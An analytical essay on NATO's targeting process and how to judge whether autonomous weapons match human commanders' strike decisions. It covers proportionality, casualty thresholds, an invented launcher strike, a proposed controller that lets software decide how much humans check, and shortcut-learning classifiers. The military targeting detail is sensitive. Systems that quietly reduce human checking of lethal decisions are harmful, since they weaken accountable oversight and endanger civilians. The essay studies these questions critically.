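# Matching autonomous weapons' targeting decisions to human military command

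## How a military strike is decided

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Western military headquarters use a long staff process to decide whether to strike a planned target. Intelligence analysts, weapons planners, lawyers and a commander each decide part of the question, under the law of armed conflict and limits set by their governments. Judging whether a machine decides as that process would first requires knowing who can refuse a strike, and on what grounds.

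NATO's manual for this process, the targeting cycle, is the *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021). It describes how a staff should work, but practice is looser. For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Ekelhof interviewed or talked with more than fifty practitioners and attended courses and exercises. She reports that the phases overlap, run in both directions and sometimes finish together. NATO also exempts close combat and self-defence from the cycle, so a soldier who returns fire does not consult a target list.

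### The law and the orders

Three legal duties apply to every strike. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in NATO's wording. The duty to take precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm looks excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available at the time.

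The standard therefore concerns what the people involved knew or should reasonably have found out before the strike, and what they expected to happen. A strike may be lawful even if it kills more civilians than anyone could have foreseen, or unlawful even if it kills nobody. The law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military gain, so somebody has to make that comparison in each case.

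Allies disagree about parts of this. NATO tells its staffs that when they doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, they should presume that it is not. The United States entered a formal reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that applying one might require more certainty than combat allows. Under NATO's text, a hospital that also houses an enemy command post keeps its protected status while it still treats patients. The United States objected to this too, arguing that an object either is a military objective or is not, and that the rule would let an enemy shield a command post by placing it in a working hospital. Two well-trained officers from allied countries could therefore disagree about the same building without either being mistaken.

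Rules of engagement are orders that apply in addition to the law and state when, against whom and within what limits the military may use force. They may be stricter than the law for policy reasons, but they may never permit what it forbids. For a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, where member governments are represented, approves them.

When their orders don't cover a situation, subordinates rely on the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the outcome the commander wants. Staffs can easily lose sight of this intent. Ekelhof quotes a warning from US Air Force doctrine that staffs absorbed in the daily routine can slide into "blind target servicing", working down the target list without a strategy.

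### Six phases

The targeting cycle begins with the commander's intent, objectives and guidance. By then the Council has approved "target sets", which are broad categories such as air defence forces, missiles or electric power. As Ekelhof points out, target selection in this sense starts before the cycle does. The commander of the joint task force, who runs the operation, translates the political aims into military objectives and specifies what the force may strike to achieve them.

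Intelligence staff do most of the work in phase two, target development. They study the enemy as a set of systems and identify which parts keep each system working. They open a folder on each candidate target, recording its identity, location, function, significance and description. Staff at least one command level above the task force coordinate a quality check of this intelligence. A validation board then checks whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement allow a strike, and whether the sources are credible. The commander or a delegate chairs the board, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. Targets that pass go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on striking them, such as limits on when or how to attack.

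The same phase contributes to the no-strike list, which covers places and things that law or policy protects. A force may attack only a listed target that has lost its protection, for instance a church that the enemy now uses solely to store weapons. If the Council or NATO's top operational commander, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, put the target on the list, that level must approve its removal before any attack. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do some 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work, most of it far from any weapon.

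In phase three, capabilities analysis, weapons planners match each target with a means of attack, work out the type and quantity of munitions needed, and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. Phase four is the commander's decision. The commander ranks the nominated targets, approves or removes each one, and issues the joint prioritised target list. The targets are only candidates until the commander issues this list, which is a formal order to the air, land and sea commands to engage them.

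Those commands plan the missions in phase five, and crews carry them out. The crews are still responsible for attacks decided above them. NATO requires the people who carry out an attack to follow the law and the rules of engagement too, based on the facts they have or should reasonably have obtained. In phase six, assessment, the staff examine whether the strike had the effect the commander wanted and what harm it did to civilians. They then recommend attacking again, trying a different approach, or removing the target from the list.

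### Estimating civilian harm

Collateral damage estimation is the staff's forecast of unintended casualties and destruction. NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one. A certified analyst examines the target's location and surroundings, then considers how to reduce the expected harm by changing factors such as the type of weapon, the method of attack and the hour. The analyst gives the resulting graded level to the commander. NATO describes the method as an aid to the commander's judgement on proportionality, not a replacement for it.

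The level also determines who may approve a strike. For each operation, the Council authorises how much collateral damage the force may accept. The Supreme Allied Commander delegates all or part of that authority to the task force commander, who may delegate smaller amounts further down. An officer must refer any strike that exceeds their authority to the next level of command. Where a force expresses the limit as a number of expected civilian deaths, that number is the casualty threshold. NATO's manual gives no figures. Member states often also set their own limits, and a national representative at headquarters refers any strike that exceeds them to the capital.

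The casualty threshold and proportionality are different tests, though they are easily confused. Suppose an officer's threshold is five civilian deaths. A strike expected to kill two civilians is under the threshold, but it is unlawful if the target is a single broken-down lorry of no military importance. A strike expected to kill twelve may be lawful if the target is important enough, but that officer cannot order it. NATO states explicitly that even within the approved level, the commander must decide whether the harm would be excessive. A machine that reliably applied the threshold would reproduce the rule about who decides, but it would not make the legal judgement.

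### Targets that will not wait

This process suits fixed targets such as bridges and bunkers, but not targets that can drive away. NATO distinguishes deliberate targeting, which handles known targets on a schedule or on call, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that turn up or become urgent during the current operation, usually within the same 24 hours. The most urgent are time-sensitive targets, which the commander has named in advance as warranting immediate attack.

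For these the staff follow a shorter sequence:

- Find: an analyst or a sensor picks something up, and someone decides whether it deserves attention.
- Fix: specialists identify it, pin down its position, make a first assessment of the risks and work out how much time there is.
- Track: surveillance stays on the target without a break, to keep the identification good and to watch how civilians move around it.
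- Target: the staff check the rules of engagement and the collateral damage estimate, choose a weapon, and obtain final approval.
- Engage: the force attacks, and someone keeps watching.
- Assess: the staff judge the result quickly, in case there is a chance to strike again.

NATO adds a step called "exploit" before the last one, for any opportunity that the attack opens up.

This speed is possible because the commander has made many decisions beforehand, in general terms. They are recorded in a matrix with one row for each kind of time-sensitive target. The sample matrix in NATO's manual has a row for a loaded Scud, a ballistic missile on a mobile launcher. Such a launcher takes priority over every planned target. Only the task force commander may approve the attack, the authorised collateral damage level is 5, and identification needs input from both the intelligence and the operations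 staff. If the launcher is within range of NATO forces or key infrastructure, the instruction is to engage it at once with any available asset.

Positive identification is the step most likely to suffer when a strike is rushed. It means being reasonably certain of what an object does, where it is, and that it is a valid military objective. The commander sets the minimum evidence required, which may mean data from several independent sensors if the target is in a town. The commander may also accept more risk to strike a fleeting target, but the legal duties do not change.

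### A launcher beside an apartment block

A fictional case shows how the pieces fit. Every fact and figure in it is invented.

An allied force is using an airfield outside a town. The enemy's lorry-mounted rocket launchers can fire a salvo and drive off within minutes. The commander's matrix lists loaded launchers within range of the airfield as time-sensitive targets. The task force commander must approve any strike on them, and can do so only if it is expected to kill no more than five civilians. Strikes expected to kill more go to the Supreme Allied Commander. At 06:10 a surveillance drone films a long vehicle parked forty metres from a five-storey apartment block, where most of the residents are still at home.

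The strike can fail at each of these points:

1. Weeks earlier, the Council and the commander wrote the limits. Had the Council left missile forces out of the target sets, or had the commander barred strikes inside the town, nobody at a lower level could have approved this one.
2. At 06:10 an intelligence analyst watching the drone's film decides whether the vehicle is worth a closer look. A mobile crane has much the same outline. If she takes it for a crane, the matter ends there.
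3. At 06:14 a second sensor shows launch tubes with rockets in them, and the intelligence and operations staff agree on the identification. If the tubes were empty, the vehicle would still be a military objective, but it would fall outside the matrix row and much of the urgency would go.
4. From 06:14 a drone operator keeps the vehicle in view. If it slips behind the block and a similar vehicle comes out, the identification has lapsed and the staff must start again.
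5. At 06:20 a weapons planner and a collateral damage analyst compare options. A large bomb would probably kill twelve residents. A smaller guided munition, coming in from the side away from the block, would probably kill three. With only the large bomb to hand, the task force commander would have to refuse or send the request upward.
6. At 06:25 the legal adviser gives an opinion. She has no veto, because responsibility for targeting rests with the commander. But she can advise that the attack would be unlawful, or ask for more intelligence on who is in the building, and the launcher may be gone before the answer comes.
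7. At 06:27 the representative of the country that owns the aircraft checks the strike against national limits. If he refuses, the force needs another country's aircraft or none.
8. At 06:30 the task force commander decides. Three expected deaths are within the threshold, so the open question is whether they are excessive. The rockets are loaded and the airfield is full of aircraft and crews, and the commander approves. Faced with the same three deaths and a launcher that could neither fire nor move, the commander might well refuse.
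9. At 06:36 the pilot takes a last look. A school bus pulling up beside the launcher would oblige her to hold off. The street is empty, and she releases the weapon.

Because assessment happens after this strike, it can only prevent further ones. If the first munition only damages the launcher, the staff have to estimate civilian harm again before a second attack, and by then there may be rescuers in the street.

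The outcome depended on what the vehicle was, who was near it, how much destroying it was worth that morning, and what the orders allowed. The pilot could see only some of this herself and relied on other people for the rest.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can proceed without the operator's input. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

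Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how specific the operator's choice of target is. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. In the launcher case, a homing missile that the staff send against the vehicle beside the apartment block is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself over the last few kilometres. A drone sent to circle the town and attack any launcher of that model is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and could call it off.

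A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or plans for a person who decides. One example is a program that searches the drone's footage for launchers and puts this one at the top of an analyst's screen. The department's directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover such a program, even though the program may influence which vehicle the force attacks more than the missile's guidance does. Coverage depends partly on where the software is installed, because the directive does apply if the same function is built into the weapon to point out possible targets to its operator.

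As of 2026, international talks have produced no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The primer also notes that the American categories are based on the operator's role, not the technology's sophistication. Some of the dispute is about wording. The US Defense Department's 2012 text said "human operator", and its 2023 text dropped "human". But the new text defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) observed, so the change seems to matter little.

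Military use of AI is spreading while its terms remain loosely defined. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the American definitions and says that no one in the field can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee finished a draft in June that would write into law the directive's review procedure and its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition.

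Ekelhof makes a more basic objection, to the idea that selection happens in the weapon at all. She argues that people select targets in several phases of the cycle, often with no weapon involved, and that the debate should be about autonomous targeting rather than autonomous weapons. The launcher case partly supports her. The Council selected when it approved missile forces as a target set, and the commander selected again when loaded launchers went into the matrix. The directive's definition covers a later and narrower act, the step from "launchers of this kind" to "this launcher, here, now". That morning, the step took twenty-six minutes, from the first sighting to the pilot's last look, and included eight of the nine points at which the strike could have failed.

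## Listing the decisions the weapon takes over

Before comparing a weapon with a headquarters, an evaluator has to establish which of the headquarters' decisions the weapon now makes. The nine points at which the strike on the launcher beside the apartment block could have failed can serve as a checklist. For each one the evaluator notes who or what decides once the weapon is in use, on what information, at what time, and whether anyone can still reverse the decision. Each entry then falls under one of four headings:

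- The machine makes the decision.
- The machine informs a person, who makes it.
- A person makes it, but earlier and in more general terms.
- Nobody makes it any more.

A weapon's manual describes only what the weapon does, so it is easy to miss the decisions that officers used to make and that nobody makes any more.

### Carrying out a decision or informing it

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) offer a starting point for sorting the entries. They say that an autonomous weapon carries out a targeting decision, while a decision-support system helps a person to make one. They place autonomous weapons in a single phase of the targeting cycle, mission execution, and decision-support systems in several. Before a mission, these systems nominate and rank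 targets, for example by flagging a person whose habits resemble those of people already under suspicion. During it, they track targets. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system, for instance, reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. Afterwards, they help assess the damage. In 2025, their use in setting a campaign's goals was probably more hoped for than actually happening.

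The entry "selects the target" needs to be split, because the decision is only partly the weapon's. Blanchard and Bruun point out that people make general decisions in advance, often about types of target, and the weapon applies them to particular targets during the attack. For example, a commander chooses launchers of a certain model, and the weapon chooses a specific vehicle. Engineers at the manufacturer also contribute by deciding which shapes and heat signatures count as a launcher, perhaps years earlier and with no particular town in mind. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* uses a scenario in which a strike kills six noncombatants to argue that the designers' and campaign planners' control matters as well as the operator's.

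Some equipment needs two lists because the same hardware can run in different modes. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. A decision-support system can also move from one heading to another. Blanchard and Bruun say that if the operator has no time to question its recommendations and approves them all, the force is in effect using an autonomous weapon. The entry "Informs a person" is therefore provisional until someone has checked that the person can disagree in the time available.

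### Ekelhof's objection

Ekelhof would say that a list built around the weapon starts too late. She argues that many participants in the debate treat selecting and attacking targets as functions of the weapon, and so look for human control in the moments around firing. By then, people have already made many of the important choices, often before anyone has assigned a weapon or even decided to use one rather than electronic or psychological means. Each choice limits what people later in the process can decide.

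On this view, software with no weapon attached belongs on the list too. A program that filters surveillance footage determines which footage an analyst sees. One that labels a figure "combatant" goes some way towards putting that person on a target list. Ekelhof cites research on American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the whole process, including planning and training, and not just on the aircraft. Those drones had human operators, so human control of the weapon was evidently not enough to reduce civilian casualties.

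Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine officer and legal researcher, describes the same NATO process in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*. He agrees that planning does much to keep an attack lawful, but he singles out for the closest scrutiny the decision after which people can no longer influence the violent effects. For a sniper, this is the decision to pull the trigger. For a cruise missile that its operators can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch, when reprogramming stops being feasible. For an aircraft programmed to hunt tanks in an area, it is the decision to launch. Whoever makes that decision has to judge the present situation, the weapon's likely behaviour, what might change before it strikes, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and orders require.

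An evaluator can use both accounts, because Ekelhof gives reasons to include many decisions in the list and Roorda gives reasons to mark the last point in it where a person can change the result.

### Three weapons

The table applies the method to a gun that defends a ship against missiles, a loitering munition (a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles until it finds something to attack), and a drone that finishes its attack after jamming cuts its radio link. The entries are for typical designs, and a particular model may differ.

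| Decision | Missile-defence gun in automatic mode | Loitering munition sent to an area | Drone that loses its link |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kinds of thing to attack | Designers and crew, beforehand | Designers and commander, beforehand | Commander, beforehand |
| Whether this object is one of them | Machine | Machine | People, before the link fails |
| Keeping hold of the target | Machine | Machine | Operator, then machine |
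| How many civilians the attack would harm | Crew, in general terms, on choosing the mode | Staff, for the area as a whole | Staff, for this target |
| Whether that harm is excessive | Commander or crew, in general terms, beforehand | Commander, once, for any attack the munition may make | Commander, for this target |
| Last look before the attack | Crew, if they are quick enough | Operator, if one is watching; otherwise nobody | Nobody |
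| Last point at which a person can change the result | The crew's override, or switching on if there is no time to use it | Launch, or the last chance to recall it | The moment the link fails |

The staff process is a poor match for defensive guns such as the American Phalanx, which search for an incoming missile, track it, fire at it and assess whether they have destroyed it. Ekelhof leaves such systems out of her analysis because self-defence involves no elaborate targeting process, allows less time to plan and is subject to fewer policy constraints. A missile seconds from hitting the ship leaves no time for a board to meet, so the fair comparison is with a crew at a console. The most important human decision is when to switch to automatic, which depends on who else is flying nearby, because the system may hit friendly aircraft. In 2003 a Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a US Navy F-18,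 and Ekelhof lists the American investigations among those still relevant to automated weapons.

Ekelhof's argument is most useful for the loitering munition, because people make many decisions before launch that an inquiry starting at the munition's dive would miss. But those decisions were not meant to be sufficient on their own. When the commander in the launcher case put loaded launchers into the matrix, that settled their priority and who could approve a strike. It left open whether three deaths in a particular apartment block would be excessive, because an officer was going to consider that on the morning of the strike. If the force sends a munition to circle the town instead, the commander's decision still applies, but it is not clear who judges whether the deaths would be excessive. An inquiry that looked only at the early phases would miss this problem.

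In the case of the drone with the broken link, suppose that the commander has approved the strike on the launcher, the pilot has locked the drone's camera onto it, and jamming cuts the video a minute before impact. Under the American definitions this is a semi-autonomous weapon, since an operator selected that vehicle. Nearly the whole staff process remains in place, but the pilot can no longer take a last look at the target or hold off for the school bus. If the launcher goes behind the block and a similar vehicle comes out, the drone's software may break off the attack, or it may lock onto the second vehicle and so select a target that nobody approved. For this weapon, the evaluator therefore needs to examine the final minute and find out which response the designers programmed.

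### Approvals that go out of date

In the staffed strike, six minutes passed between the commander's approval and the pilot's last look. Suppose that at 05:30 the commander had instead approved the launch of a loitering munition, which found the launcher at 07:40. The approval would be more than two hours old and would have applied to launchers in general rather than to that one.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats it as a core problem that the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, where or when, because the environment triggers it. The attack is lawful only if that person's assumptions still hold when the weapon strikes. For example, a house stops being a military objective once enemy troops have left it, and a family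 may walk up to a vehicle that stood alone an hour earlier.

Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. One interpretation is that it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say that it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon directly endangers anything in its area that fits the target profile, even before its sensors find it. The difference affects the evaluator's list. If the attack begins at activation, the people who launch the weapon must make a judgement they can defend for its whole flight, whereas if it begins at detection, the legal assessment is due when there may be no person to make it.

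Commanders can shorten the delay or make it matter less. Roorda suggests a smaller area, a shorter mission, fewer types of target, a cordon to keep people out, or an advance warning. A munition that can fly for ten minutes over an empty valley leaves little time or opportunity for the facts to change. The list should therefore include the longest possible gap between approval and attack, and what could change during it. Roorda also notes that, paradoxically, a commander may want to restrict a more sophisticated weapon more tightly, because its behaviour is harder to foresee.

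The duty to do everything feasible to cancel an unlawful attack is harder to preserve than the original approval. It takes effect once the problem "becomes apparent". In the launcher case, the pilot would have seen the school bus through the windscreen, but when nobody is watching a munition, the problem may not become apparent to anyone. The munition's camera may well record the bus, but that won't stop the attack unless the designers gave the software a category for buses and an instruction to hold off. One could argue that "everything feasible" obliges the force to keep someone watching wherever the link allows it. Either way, for each fact that ought to stop an attack, the evaluator should write down who or what would detect it and how the order to stop would reach the weapon in time.

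### Colleagues who disagree, and facts off camera

On NATO's targeting boards, legal, political and other advisers sit with officers from the land, sea, air and special forces and with national representatives. Ekelhof reports that after hearing them, the commander approves the target, refuses it, or suspends it, for instance because there is too little intelligence. A munition can keep circling, but this is only a crude equivalent of suspension because nobody is necessarily gathering the missing information in the meantime.

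The value of a second opinion depends on its independence. In the launcher case, the intelligence and operations staff both had to agree on the identification. If designers replace them with one classifier that examines two images, there are still two checks, but they are more likely to fail together. Separate sensors and separately trained programs would recover some of the independence. The national representative, who applies another government's limits, is harder to replace. A programmer can load those limits into the weapon beforehand, but cannot replicate the representative's ability to telephone his capital about a case that nobody foresaw.

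Losing a discussion does not always make targeting decisions worse. Ekelhof herself says that a process with so many people, organisations and languages is prone to mistakes, and that machines might reduce them or produce different ones. If a review step has never changed the outcome of a strike, removing it may do no harm. Records of past boards would help identify which steps matter, particularly records of targets that one member wanted to strike and another persuaded the commander to reject.

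The staff also know things that no sensor over the target can detect. Analysts may value a target for its place in a larger system, as when an air-defence network depends on a minor relay station. They may know that a hospital served as a command post last week and that patients have since returned, a case similar to one Ekelhof gives. In the launcher case, much of the military advantage came from the aircraft and crews on the airfield. If they had all left by 07:40, the munition's sensor readings of the launcher would have been the same, but the case for accepting three civilian deaths would have been much weaker.

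The weapon can carry some of this knowledge, such as the coordinates of places on the no-strike list. Anything that changes after launch has to be sent by radio, if the weapon has a link. The weapon may also have information the staff lack, because its camera is closer to the target and its picture is newer. So the evaluator should identify which facts the staff had and the weapon lacked, and vice versa, and ask whether each could have changed the decision.

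### Letting software choose what people check

Other designs change the division of work between people and software from one target to the next. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* (Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, 2022), from the US Army War College, proposes one for a war against a major power, with thousands of targets a day. Software could search satellite images in seconds, but a backlog would form if analysts had to re-inspect every detection. The design therefore includes a controller, a program that decides for each target how much of the software's work people must verify.

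The controller's two main inputs are the classifier's confidence that it has found a particular type of target and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with something like a dial. Both run from 0 to 100. The controller sorts them into low, moderate and high using fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories, so a score of 65 isn't treated very differently from one of 67. Nine rules, one for each combination, then set the level of human involvement. It is highest when confidence and risk tolerance are both low, and lowest when both are high.

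In the paper's worked example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. Four of the nine rules therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A rule has a value of 0 if it calls for minimum involvement, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. If two of the four rules call for moderate involvement, one for minimum and one for maximum, the weighted average is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 1) = 0.5. An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement, one above 0.75 means maximum, and anything between means moderate, so this target gets moderate involvement.

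At the maximum level, a person verifies the output of every step before the next step begins. At the minimum level, software detects the target, matches it with a weapon and checks the risk to civilians and friendly forces, and a person sees the case only at the end. The moderate level works like the minimum unless the confidence score or the risk assessment fails to meet a strict threshold, in which case a person inspects that step. An officer always gives the final authorisation, so the design stays on the decision-support side of SIPRI's line. But the evaluator's list gains an entry, because at the moderate level the software decides whether a person examines the identification before the final stage.

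Lowrance and colleagues treat the confidence score as the probability that the classifier is right. This is true only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the vehicles it scores at 90 per cent are what it says they are. In an invented case of 100 vehicles with that score, a calibrated classifier would misidentify about ten, while an overconfident one might misidentify about forty. The controller would still apply the same light supervision to all 100, because it relies on the score.

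The usual way classifiers produce the score does not guarantee that it is calibrated. The network assigns each type of target a raw number, and a formula called softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum. Raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0 for launcher, tank and lorry become 94, 5 and 2 per cent after rounding. Raw numbers of 14, 11 and 10 give the same percentages, because only the differences between them matter. If the object is a mobile crane, and the designers included neither cranes nor a "none of these" category, softmax still divides 100 per cent among launcher, tank and lorry, and the launcher may get nearly all of it.

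Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes on images unlike their training data, such as when a system trained on exposed targets in summer is used on half-hidden ones in winter. The controller helps with these mistakes only if the score drops when they happen. It can't help with targets the classifier misses, because a missed target has no score. Lowrance and colleagues recommend that analysts look for missed targets by spot-checking raw images without cues from the software.

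An accurate score can still leave out facts that matter to the decision. Being 95 per cent sure that a vehicle is a launcher doesn't establish whether it is loaded or who lives next to it. The design includes a separate estimate of the danger to civilians, and its designers say that engineers could add further inputs to the controller. The risk dial is cruder. The designers expect it to stay at one setting for some time, so the same tolerance may apply to a launcher in open country and one beside an apartment block. A single dial also doesn't distinguish risk to the commander's own troops from risk to civilians, although the law treats the two very differently.

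The proposal is an untested design, with experiments listed as future work. It also suggests replacing the nine rules with a program that learns when to involve people, through rewards and penalties based on whether a human had to correct its past decisions. The program would be only as good as the humans' checking. Under minimum oversight, only the final officer can correct a decision, and a wrong target that got past that officer would go into the training data as a success.

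## Choosing whether to match a commander's decisions, rules or reasons

A weapon could match a commander in at least four ways. It could approve and refuse the same strikes, obey the same rules, follow the same steps, or respond to the same facts. Matching in one way doesn't guarantee matching in the others, and each needs different evidence. The evaluator therefore has to choose a kind of match for every decision on the list before testing starts.

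### Four kinds of match

Outcome agreement means the machine and the human approve and refuse the same strikes. To measure it, an evaluator gives both the same cases, has them answer independently and counts how often their answers match. Approvals and refusals need separate counts, because a weapon that never fired would agree with the commander on every refusal. This comparison usually takes the fewest resources because nobody has to examine the software.

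A human and a machine may also agree when both are wrong. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an apparent American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls. The school had been separate from the military compound next door for at least a decade, but its classification in the targeting database was out of date. According to Tech Policy Press' *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed*, a human operator who consulted that database would have made the same mistake.

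Rule compliance means staying within the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's limits. To test it, the evaluator must work out the correct answer for each case from the rule, rather than copy what an officer did. This is easy for a casualty threshold of five, once someone has estimated the deaths, but harder for other rules. Schieman, in an article on machines and the laws of war, names three difficulties: the rules differ in kind, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them requires reasoning about the whole situation. The law also permits a commander to attack a lawful target but doesn't oblige her to, and she may refuse because munitions are short or a truce is near. A weapon that attacked anyway would comply with the law but not match her decision.

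Step agreement means that the machine answers the same intermediate questions as the staff and gives the same answers. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, break a simple decision into such steps. An attacker spots a civilian lorry, loaded with building supplies, in an area where enemy forces operate. To avoid attacking it unlawfully, a soldier or a machine must recognise it as a vehicle rather than a gun emplacement, a lorry rather than a tank, civilian rather than military, and carrying building supplies rather than ammunition. Suppose a weapon mistakes the lorry for a tank belonging to its own side. It correctly holds fire, but it may well attack the next lorry. To catch this error, the evaluator needs software that reports a result at each step.

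Even a complete record of steps can mislead, because a program might estimate civilian deaths correctly and log the figure, but not use it when choosing whether to attack. Reason agreement rules this out by requiring the machine's decision to change when, and only when, the facts change in a way that would change the human's decision. An evaluator can test for it with pairs of cases that differ in a single fact. For the launcher beside the apartment block, the evaluator could empty the tubes, clear the airfield of aircraft, or bring a school bus into the street, and check that the machine's decision changes whenever the commander's does. The evaluator would also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the launcher's paint, and check that the decision stays the same.

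A machine can pass this test without understanding anything, since the test measures only how its decisions vary. Because there is no limit to the facts that might vary, testing can make it more likely that the machine's reasons match the commander's, but can't establish this for every case.

### Two weapons with a perfect score

In an invented example, engineers train image classifiers for two autonomous weapons to find rocket launchers. The enemy usually parks its launchers on gravel pads at the edge of woods, so the training photographs of launchers show gravel, while the others show open fields. One classifier learns to respond to the launcher and the other to the gravel. The engineers test both weapons on 200 scenes, and both make the same decision as the commander would have made in every scene.

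| Scene | Number in the test | Commander | Weapon that responds to launchers | Weapon that responds to terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher on a gravel pad | 100 | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| Open field, no launcher | 100 | Holds fire | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Launcher in a street | 0 | Attacks | Attacks | Holds fire |
| School bus on a gravel pad | 0 | Holds fire | Holds fire | Attacks |

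Both weapons score 200 out of 200 on outcome agreement, and neither has broken a rule. Another ten thousand scenes of the same two kinds would not tell them apart, because launchers and gravel always appear together in those scenes. A single scene with a launcher off gravel, or with gravel but no launcher, would reveal the difference. If one scene in ten in the next campaign has one without the other, the terrain weapon will still agree with the commander nine times out of ten, but it will attack every bus that stops on a gravel pad.

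Reports on each step might not expose the problem, because a classifier that has to give separate results for "vehicle", "launcher" and "loaded" could base all three on the gravel.

Classifiers do learn such shortcuts. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes one that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies without a mistake. It was responding to snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures but not the husky pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The paper also repeats a story about software that allegedly confused enemy and friendly tanks because its training pictures showed enemy tanks under cloudy skies and friendly tanks under clear skies.

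The weapon that responds to launchers has so far passed only the identification test. If it attacks loaded and empty launchers alike, or attacks after the last aircraft has left the airfield, its decisions still don't change with the circumstances as the commander's would.

### Tracking and tracing

Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for the control he thought people must keep over each attack, but he left its meaning vague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply a theory, starting from the work of Fischer and Ravizza, two philosophers of free will. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it is their own and responds to reasons. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go out and help a person in the street but be unable to act on it, so the process that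 keeps them inside doesn't respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to people and machines acting together, and derive two conditions that they regard as necessary for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. In one example, a television viewer sees Federer serving for the match at Wimbledon, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. In fact rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, though Federer does go on to win. The viewer's belief is true, but he would have held it even if Federer had lost, so he doesn't know that Federer won. The terrain weapon is right about launchers in much the same way.

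For a weapon, tracking has two parts. The system must correctly register whether children are at the target, and its behaviour must change as the relevant people's reasons change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system that works with probabilities to qualify, but someone has to set a threshold for how reliable it must be. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later tried to turn the condition into design requirements for cars that switch between human and automatic driving.

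The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Nobody meets both parts if the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend the condition mainly to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, though it also helps identify whom to blame afterwards.

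They use tracing to criticise Roorda, the Dutch officer who argues that following NATO's targeting procedure can keep an autonomous weapon under control. They agree that a person can control a weapon from a distance and hours in advance. But they doubt that commanders can judge everything the procedure would require, including how the weapon will behave in a particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could switch it off at once.

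Tracking is close to reason agreement, but comparing decisions cannot establish tracing, because a weapon might vary its decisions exactly as a commander would without anyone understanding how. The terrain weapon fails both tracking and tracing, because it responds to the wrong thing and everyone involved believes that it finds launchers.

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks the tracking condition demands too much. He argues that a thermostat is under its owner's control even though it can't respond to the owner's moral reasons, such as the need to keep a room warm for a visiting colleague who falls ill in the cold. No law requires weapons to respond to reasons either. Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell tanks from cars, but can't tell tanks from bulldozers. He says an officer can use it responsibly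 by keeping it away from building sites and farmland, or by sending it at night, when the farmers are at home.

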